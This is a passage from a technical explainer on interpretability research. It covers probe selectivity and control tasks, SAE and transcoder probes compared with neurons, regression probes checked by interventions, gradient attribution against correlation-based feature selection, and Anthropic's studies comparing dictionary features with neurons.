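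The researchers do not claim that these neurons respond to only one thing. The French neuron was also active on French names in other languages, many of the code neurons were inactive in comments, and a random sample of text would miss a second meaning if it were rare enough. Larger models also do not have more dedicated neurons for every property. Detecting programming languages and facts about people took fewer neurons in larger models, but detecting parts of speech and compound words took about as many as in smaller ones. A larger model may also split one neuron for words in capitals into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, which makes the general property harder to detect with a single neuron.

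### What a probe can learn without the concept

A probe with many weights may learn a task that the network itself does not represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

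Suppose two probes are tested on 100 words, each a noun or a verb. Ninety are words whose part of speech never changes, and the other ten are the word "run", five times as a noun and five times as a verb. A probe that recognizes each word and has memorized one answer for it gets 95 right on the real task and all 100 on the control task, so its selectivity is −5. A probe that can read only the part of speech gets 100 on the real task and about 50 on the control task, where part of speech doesn't help, so its selectivity is about 50. The probes differ by only 5 points in accuracy on the real task, but by about 55 in selectivity.

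Hewitt and Liang found a similar gap in ELMo, a language model from 2018, on a task with 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy may therefore come from the second probe's greater capacity to memorize.

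Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, and the probe uses their identities to guess the part of speech.

Control tasks have two known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for such a task only memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so it also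 depends on how easily the word can be identified from the activations.

A suitable control depends on what the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a hidden state. A probe could do well by identifying only the state's position and using the success rate at that position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes' AUC exceeds this control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

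A probe on one neuron has only a weight and a threshold, so it cannot memorize a vocabulary. The risk comes from selecting the neuron. Suppose 10,000 neurons vary independently and are unrelated to a concept. On 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the best of them will still have an AUC of about 0.66 by chance. Its AUC will fall to about 0.5 on new examples, so the test in step 3 needs examples that were not used to select the neuron.

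### SAE features against ordinary probes

The same procedure also applies to dictionary features. If an SAE splits activity into the concepts the model uses, a probe on a few well-chosen features should have an advantage, especially when the training data are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment, spam, grammatical errors and whether a headline appeared on the front page.

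They used the residual stream at the last token of each text in Gemma 2 9B, Google's language model, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, all of which used the residual stream directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data. They chose on validation data because picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have inflated the SAE results. They then compared the practitioner's test AUC with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the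 average test AUC.

They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- *Scarce data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Unbalanced classes:* between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- *Wrong labels:* up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Shifted data:* eight tasks with test texts of a different kind, such as translations or altered names.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data are unreliable in the other two cases, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

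The results also depended on the strength of the baseline. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used features from every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features in this way on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. When they let the baseline learn which tokens to use, the figure fell to 8.7%.

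One result favoured a single feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences and appeared to differ from the labels in a standard grammar dataset where those labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels they checked. On those sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression or a probe on 128 features did, perhaps because one feature has too little freedom to fit wrong labels. Over all the sentences, the methods were about equally accurate.

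SAE features did not improve prediction in this experiment, but that does not show that the features are wrong. They contain no information that the baseline lacks, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true concepts might help a probe only a little. The baselines also used the residual stream, so the experiment does not show how features compare with neurons.

### The test on 1,500 two-word phrases

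Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, added the missing comparison by running the 113 tasks on both the neurons and the transcoder features of eight models. This was part of a larger study of transcoder features that copy single neurons. With one neuron or one feature per task, neurons had the higher average AUC in every model, by 0.011 to 0.071. The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently the compound-word tasks from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

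Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test of this kind. From a billion tokens of web text, they took word pairs that occur at least 3,000 times and kept the 1,500 whose words appear together most often relative to chance. For each phrase, they built a dataset of 1,600 contexts that contain it and 1,600 that contain only one of its words. They then took the best single neuron or feature for each phrase in the first six layers and checked whether the phrase was present at its strongest activation in web text.

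| Model and unit | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Phrase in the strongest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

The AUC columns give the range of average AUCs across the six layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a mean AUC of 0.988 for Gemma's neurons but don't state how many neurons each probe used. That value fits the results for eight neurons, and the AUC for a single neuron is about 0.1 lower.

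The last column separates the units far more sharply than AUC does. Qwen's single neurons have an AUC of about 0.95, yet the phrase appears in their strongest context less than 1% of the time. The table's Qwen transcoder learned to reconstruct the layer's output from shorter and longer portions of its feature list. A plain transcoder for the same model had the same AUC, but the phrase appeared in the strongest context for only 2.6% of its features, so a transcoder's result in the last column depends heavily on how it is trained.

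The result also depends on the network. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. These MLPs contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. For the best neurons in Gemma 4 26B, the strongest context contained the phrase 20.1% of the time.

The strongest-context check is strict because it uses only one context per neuron. A neuron that responds equally to a hundred phrases would pass for about one of them, even though it helps detect all hundred. A result near 0% therefore means that nearly every neuron checked responds more strongly to something else, as the early neurons in Pythia did, but these neurons may still respond to the phrase.

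### How a rare concept can give a misleading AUC

A phrase that occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens occurs three times in a million. Suppose a neuron has only the values 0 and 1. It is active on every occurrence of the phrase, on 1% of the negative examples in the test, and on 0.1% of the other tokens in ordinary text. For such a neuron,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of positives on which it is active and $f$ is the share of negatives.

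| | Test set | A million tokens of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active where the phrase is present | 1,600 of 1,600 | 3 of 3 |
| Active where it is absent | 16 of 1,600 | about 1,000 of 999,997 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.3% |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.05 |

In ordinary text, only 3 of the neuron's roughly 1,003 activations come from the phrase, so the phrase is a poor description of what the neuron responds to. Yet the AUC is higher than in the test set. AUC compares one positive example with one negative example at a time, so it is unaffected by there being 333,000 negatives for every positive. For the phrase to account for even half of the neuron's activity, the neuron would have to activate on at most three of every million other tokens. At three per million, its AUC would be 0.9999985, which cannot be distinguished from 0.9995 with 3,200 test examples.

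The negative examples add to the problem. Each contains one of the phrase's two words, so a neuron can have a perfect AUC even if an unrelated phrase activates it more strongly.

Precision and F1 can mislead in the same way if the test set has too many positives. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but when they counted its activations in a larger body of text, fewer than half were on paper titles. Most of the others were on section titles. This neuron had a coherent meaning broader than its label, whereas the compound-word neurons responded to unrelated phrases. Precision can be equally low in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the contexts in which the neuron is active.

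## Whether a direction that can be decoded is one the network uses

A probe can read a quantity perfectly from a unit that has no influence on the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a tiny network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden units:

$$a_1 = i + j, \qquad a_2 = i + j + k, \qquad a_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = a_2$$

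Unit 1 equals $i + j$ exactly, so a probe on it makes no errors. But the output weights of units 1 and 3 are zero, and the network would work just as well without them. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that the network adds $i$ and $j$ first and then adds $k$.

A form of patching called an interchange intervention reveals the mistake. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The intervention replaces the value of unit 1 with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6). If the network added $k$ to unit 1, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. The hypothesis predicts exactly 12, so the test would also reject it if the output changed to any other number.

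In 2021, two papers gave the first large demonstrations that a language model may not use a property that a probe can decode. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a probe's accuracy shows that a property matters for the model's task. Both papers argue that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses the property.

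### A large weight on a channel without the signal

Brain-imaging researchers had already found that a decoder's weights can mislead in a related way. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) starts with an example like the two neurons with shared noise in the discussion of sparse probing. It has two recording channels, such as electrodes. Channel 1 records the signal plus a heartbeat and channel 2 records only the heartbeat, yet the best decoder gives both channels weights of equal size.

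In their next example, the channel without the signal gets the larger weight. The experimental condition shifts the mean of channel 1 to 1.5 or −1.5, while the mean of channel 2 is always 0. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. Because the noise tends to go up in one channel when it goes down in the other, adding channel 2 cancels some of it. The best weights are 1 and 2, which leave a noise variance of

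$$1.02 + 2^2 \times 0.15 + 2 \times 2 \times (-0.30) = 0.42$$

The signal is as strong as before, so the correlation with the condition rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92. Channel 2 alone has a correlation of 0.04.

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction: multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. The result, called the activation pattern, is each channel's covariance with the decoder's output. Here the total variance of channel 1 is 3.27, because the two conditions add 2.25 to the noise, and the pattern is

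$$3.27 \times 1 - 0.30 \times 2 = 2.67, \qquad -0.30 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 = 0$$

Channel 2 now correctly gets zero, but the pattern shows only where the signal is present. For a probe that reads $i + j$ from the adding network, the pattern has equal values for units 1 and 2, although the output depends only on unit 2.

To find out what the network uses, one has to intervene on the network itself, because intervening on the decoder's inputs only shows what the decoder uses. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one input among the samples and measures how much worse the decoder performs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that this measure can assign importance to a channel that contains only noise. That result is correct for the decoder, which does use the channel.

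### Why plain regression favours quiet directions

In the workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) carried out such interventions for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. They compared fitting the probe by ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error, with fitting it by ridge regression, which adds a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

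Their analysis uses the principal components of the activations. These are directions at right angles to each other, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated over the dataset. The squared error then has no terms that mix two directions, so each direction's weight can be found separately. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. The weight $w$ minimises

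$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means that $w$ times $(\lambda + \sum_j z_j^2)$ equals $\sum_j f_j z_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of examples $n$ turns the sums into averages, so

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

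If a direction is unrelated to the target, its true covariance with the target is zero, but in a sample of $n$ examples chance typically produces a covariance of about $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction and $\sigma_f$ is that of the target. Least squares divides this covariance by the variance $\sigma_v^2$, giving a weight of about $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which is larger when the activations vary less along the direction.

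Here is a calculation for 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Direction related to the target | Unrelated quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.6 | 0.00011 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the quiet direction has 98% of the probe's squared weight, although it typically changes the prediction by only about 0.01. The probe's vector therefore points almost entirely along a direction that adds almost nothing to its accuracy. The penalty prevents this by adding $\lambda/n$, here 1.25, to every denominator.

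As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the probe's weights gradually become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label, which for a least-squares probe are also Haufe's activation pattern. Too strong a penalty makes the weights pick up noise from the directions that vary most, because chance covariance is largest there.

### Interventions on the probe's direction

To judge a probe's direction, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which works as follows:

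1. Start from a random direction $v$ of length one.
2. Run the model on a base input, but replace its activation's component along $v$ with the component from a source input. The change to the activation is $\Delta a = (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$.
3. Measure how far the output is from the one that the source's value should produce.
4. Adjust $v$ by gradient descent to reduce this error, with the model's weights fixed, and repeat for other pairs of inputs.

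Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained directly on the results of interventions, so it should do well on them. Its score shows roughly how well a single direction can do. Comparing that score with those of probes is more informative, because probes are trained on a different objective.

One of the two tests used a small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model. The Markov model has three hidden states. It moves between them at random, and its current state determines how likely each visible symbol is. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probabilities of the hidden states, which together are called the belief. Both the belief and the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated exactly. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read the belief, steered the activations until a probe's reading matched a new belief,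 and checked whether the transformer's prediction changed to the correct one for that belief.

The other test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. The probes decoded the birth year from the residual stream at the last token of the name, in layer 8. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, an interchange along a direction the model uses should move the predicted digit from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's expected digit after the interchange and the source person's digit.

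| Test and direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
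| Birth year, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both tests, the most accurate probe had almost no effect on the output. On the birth-year task, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved this loss, but even with DAS the typical error was still about 25 years, so no single direction gave full control over the model's answer.

The ridge and DAS directions are 26° apart, far closer than expected by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, although ridge learns its weights only from prediction. The ridge probe did get some help from the interventions, because Emneby and colleagues fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

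Emneby and colleagues also examined how the least-squares probe's weight is distributed across directions. In the Markov test, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5% of the squared weight. Its covariance cannot come from sampling, because the data contain every sequence of up to eight symbols, and they do not establish where it does come from. In Llama, the weight is spread over many directions. Directions that have no effect individually could still have one together, so they ran DAS on the 100 directions with the largest weights and found no combination that changed the answer.

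Ridge regression does not simply pick the directions that vary most. In Llama, the ridge probe gives little weight to the first principal component, even though the variance along that component is about 6,700 times the variance along the probe's direction.

The numbers in the table come from the same data that Emneby and colleagues used to fit the probes. This makes the least-squares probe look better than it is on the birth-year task, because a regression with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples can account for about half the variance of pure noise. It may also make DAS and ridge look slightly better on intervention loss. When the researchers held out 20% of the data, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have revealed the problem in Llama.

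In the Markov test, however, choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would have led to the wrong probe. The least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, but it had no effect on the output.

The evidence covers one large model and one property, and the theory covers regression, while most probes are classifiers. The theory proves that least squares is prone to a particular error, but not that ridge regression finds the direction a network uses. The error still matters for comparisons with neurons. If most of a probe's vector consists of directions along which activations vary little, a cosine near zero with every neuron's write weights is weak evidence that no neuron carries the property.

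Whether a network uses a direction also depends on which output one measures. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which transcoder features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's next token. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time, but left the score at 101.8. The two sets of features were less separate for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the token in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the truthfulness probe's own features hardly affected its score. The toxicity features may still influence later tokens, which this experiment did not measure.

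### From a feature's activity to the effect of changing it

Researchers often choose SAE features whose activations correlate with some behaviour, then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether the correlation justifies the intervention, and compare two predictions of an intervention's effect.

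One prediction uses only ordinary activity. Fit a regression line of the model's output on the feature's score over many prompts, then multiply its slope by the average change that the intervention makes. Guo and colleagues call the result the *probe-implied change*. The other prediction, the *intervention attribution*, uses the network's gradients:

$$\alpha = \text{average over prompts of } \Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)$$

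Here $H$ contains the activations at all token positions after the first, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes, and $F$ is the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each coordinate, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. The attribution is accurate for small changes but can fail for large ones, because the gradient changes as the activations change.

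If two coordinates are always equal on ordinary prompts, their activations cannot show how changing only one would affect the output. Suppose the activations on three prompts are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. A network that reads only coordinate 1 could produce these outputs, and so could one that reads only coordinate 2. Every correlation, AUC and probe coefficient would be the same for both networks. But adding 1 to coordinate 1 alone would raise the first network's output by 1 and leave the second's unchanged.

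Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If the average change has any component along which the prompts do not vary, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof allows any network that differs from the real one by a linear term, including networks that training would never produce. It also applies only to evidence from activity, because anyone with the weights can compute the gradient and see which coordinate the network uses.

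Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations vary along at most ten directions and leave nearly all others unexplored. Almost all of a typical steering vector lies outside the directions a group covers. That proportion partly reflects the design of the experiment, because larger groups would cover more directions.

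The difference between the two predictions is exactly the first term below, plus the second, minus the third:

- The *Stein residual* arises when the slope across prompts differs from the local slope. If the output is flat near 0 and near 10 but rises by 1 in between, prompts at 0 and 10 give a regression slope of 0.1. A small change at either point has no effect.
- The *omitted-variable term* arises when other activity varies along with the feature across prompts but the intervention does not change it. In the network that reads coordinate 2, a probe on coordinate 1 predicts an effect of 1 where there is none. The term also covers changes at token positions that the probe does not read.
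- The *edit–gradient covariance* arises when an intervention makes its largest changes on the prompts where the output is most sensitive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten, and the output has a sensitivity of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Ablation then lowers the output by 1 on average, while the average change times the average sensitivity gives only 0.1. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so this term is zero.

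The experiments covered four models with one SAE each and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving a word's opposite and subtracting two-digit numbers. Guo and colleagues selected features with FDFI, which ranks features by their importance for predicting the output, accounting for correlations between them. They then set each selected feature to zero and measured the change in the answer's log-probability.

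| Model | Median attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (steering) | Gradient predicts the right sign (ablation) | Probe predicts the right sign (ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Gradients predict the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, against 17 to 35% for the probe-implied change. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Random guessing would be right about half the time, but the probe often predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. This happens because the probe reads only the last token, and many features are active only on earlier ones. When Guo and colleagues averaged the feature's score over positions, nearly all of these zeros disappeared. The probe-implied change still had the opposite sign to the attribution for about one in six features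 in Llama. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it did so for 40 to 54% of features, about the same as random guessing.

Gradients also predict the size of the effect more accurately than the probe does. Their average error is 0.01 to 0.10 standard deviations of the log-probability, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the probe. Within a task, the gradient predictions have a correlation with the actual effects above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 for the Gemma models.

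For example, after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI ranks feature 102779 first among the 39 features it selected for the task and feature 99439 only 23rd.

| Feature set to zero | Size of the change to the activations | Predicted effect (gradient) | Actual effect | Probability of "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779, ranked 1st | 97.0 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.353 |
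| 99439, ranked 23rd | 24.2 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.403 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the log-probability. Removing the top-ranked feature makes a change four times as large as removing the other feature, but has less than a tenth of the effect. Removing the other feature raises the probability of the right answer, so its activity had been lowering that probability.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule required gradient-based selection to do better than FDFI on the task, and only one task qualified. The example therefore explains the problem but does not show how common it is. The same two features had much smaller effects on prompts about Lebanon and Italy. On the Italy prompt, the gradients also failed for larger changes, since removing ten features at once lowered the probability of "Italian" although the summed predictions were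 positive.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing selection rules on held-out prompts. They used each rule to choose up to ten features per task, removed those features together and measured the average effect. Features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect in 24 of the 28 than features chosen by the difference in average activation, a score often used to select neurons for sparse probes. The advantage over FDFI was uncertain, and FDFI did better on average on Gemma 2 2B. The measure favours attribution because attribution selects features for the size of their effect, and researchers are not always looking for a larger effect on one answer.

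The same reasoning applies to directions that do not come from an SAE. A neuron chosen because its activity follows a concept can also have a small effect, or one of the opposite sign, so circuit studies test neurons by intervention too.

### When the intervention is at fault

An intervention can change the output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Emneby and colleagues, found that this problem arises when interventions push activations to values that do not occur naturally. The ablation that gave a ReLU neuron a negative value is a simple example. Emneby and colleagues reduced the risk by copying only values that a real source prompt had produced. However, their interchange still combines one component from the source with everything else from the base, and that combination may never occur in an ordinary run.

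An intervention may also leave some of the property in place or change other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in the language model BERT. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The interventions were meant to change or remove the subject's number (singular or plural) without affecting the number of the other noun.

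To check the result, Canby and colleagues trained separate *validation probes* for the two nouns on data that the interventions had not used. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's prediction for the subject is to the intended one. If the intervention aims to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim is to remove the property, the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5. *Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

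| Intervention in the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: move the activation across the boundary of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe to the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove the directions of successive linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: remove a small subspace that predicts the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

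These results use each method's most reliable setting. Making an intervention stronger eventually lowered its selectivity, and no method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was the best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, while methods based on a nonlinear probe's gradient were better in the first nine.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, yet their completeness differs by a factor of three. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because AlterRep changes the value of a property, while INLP removes the property. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. After a removal, the validation probe is therefore applied to activations unlike any in its training data, so INLP's low score may partly reflect the probe's errors.

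AlterRep also had the clearest effect on BERT's behaviour. BERT normally gives the correct verb form the higher probability in 98.6% of sentences, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most settings. If AlterRep had only destroyed the information, accuracy would have been around 50%. Accuracy near zero means that BERT's output matched the changed subject. This is good evidence that BERT's last layer uses these directions, although the selectivity was 0.72, so the other noun may also have had some influence.

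A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the network may not use the direction, the edit may have been incomplete, or other components may have compensated for the loss. Validation probes can help identify an incomplete edit, but they too measure only what can be decoded. For example, an interchange along a least-squares probe's direction for birth year can move the probe's reading from 1920 to 1980, so the edit appears complete by that measure, even though Llama's answer stays the same.

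## Anthropic's comparison of dictionary features with neurons

Two studies by Anthropic contributed much to the view that dictionary features are not neurons. Both looked for a neuron whose activity matches a feature's, and compared how easy features and neurons are for people and language models to describe.

### The 512 neurons of a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations and analysed one with 4,096 features in detail.

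Bricken and colleagues began with features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They chose these features for being easy to check, so the features are not typical. A program can recognise all four kinds of text from the characters alone. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

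They then looked for a neuron that matches the Arabic feature, in three ways:

- *Strongest examples:* They searched each neuron's 20 strongest contexts for Arabic script. Only one neuron had any, in a single context.
- *Decoder weights:* The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 neurons. The three largest are negative, so the feature goes with lower activity in those neurons.
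- *Correlation:* They correlated the feature's activation with that of every neuron over about 40 million tokens and took the neuron with the highest value.

To find neurons similar to the features, Anthropic's researchers relied most on correlation, because comparing decoder weights had occasionally missed a similar neuron in earlier experiments. The neuron that correlates best with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The same neuron is the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. For the base64 feature, the best correlation is 0.18, with a neuron that also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

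Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a second transformer, which had been trained from a different random start. The matches there for the Arabic, Hebrew and base64 features had correlations of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.85. All three features therefore resemble a feature of another network far more than the Hebrew and base64 features resemble any neuron of their own. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched with neurons. Both SAEs had the same training procedure, which may explain part of the agreement between features.

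### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, to test whether typical features are also easy to interpret. The strongest activations alone can be misleading, so the researchers divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 ranges from 162 units.

A range could receive up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it, 3 for how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it, and 3 for how specific it is. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

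The gap between features and neurons is very large, but it comes from one rater using a rubric that required a single interpretation. A neuron with four clear meanings would score poorly. The result is therefore good evidence that most of these neurons are polysemantic, but it does not show that their activity is meaningless.

The researchers then automated the rating, with a method that Bills and colleagues had introduced for neurons earlier that year:

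1. They gave Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, 49 short texts with the unit's activation on each token, rounded to a scale from 0 to 9. Claude wrote a description of what activates the unit.
2. In a new conversation, they gave Claude the description and 60 other texts of nine tokens each. Claude predicted the activation on all 540 tokens.
3. The unit's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

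Given a description of each unit, Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same descriptions to predict each unit's effect on the output. It received 100 tokens, half from those the unit promotes most and half random, and had to pick out the promoted ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

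The activation score depends heavily on which texts are used in the test. Ten of the 60 were random, and the rest either came from contexts where the unit is active or contained the tokens that activate it most, placed in other contexts. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the texts by how common they are in ordinary data, the scores of many features dropped almost to zero, while those of neurons changed less. Features are rarely active, so nearly all the weight then falls on tokens where the right prediction is zero, and a few false positives lower the score sharply. The reweighted scores do not show that features are harder to describe, but they do show that the size of the features' advantage depends on how the texts are weighted. Features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median activation score than those from the trained model, so a high score does not require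 a trained network.

### A million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model can do little more than continue common patterns of text, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers.

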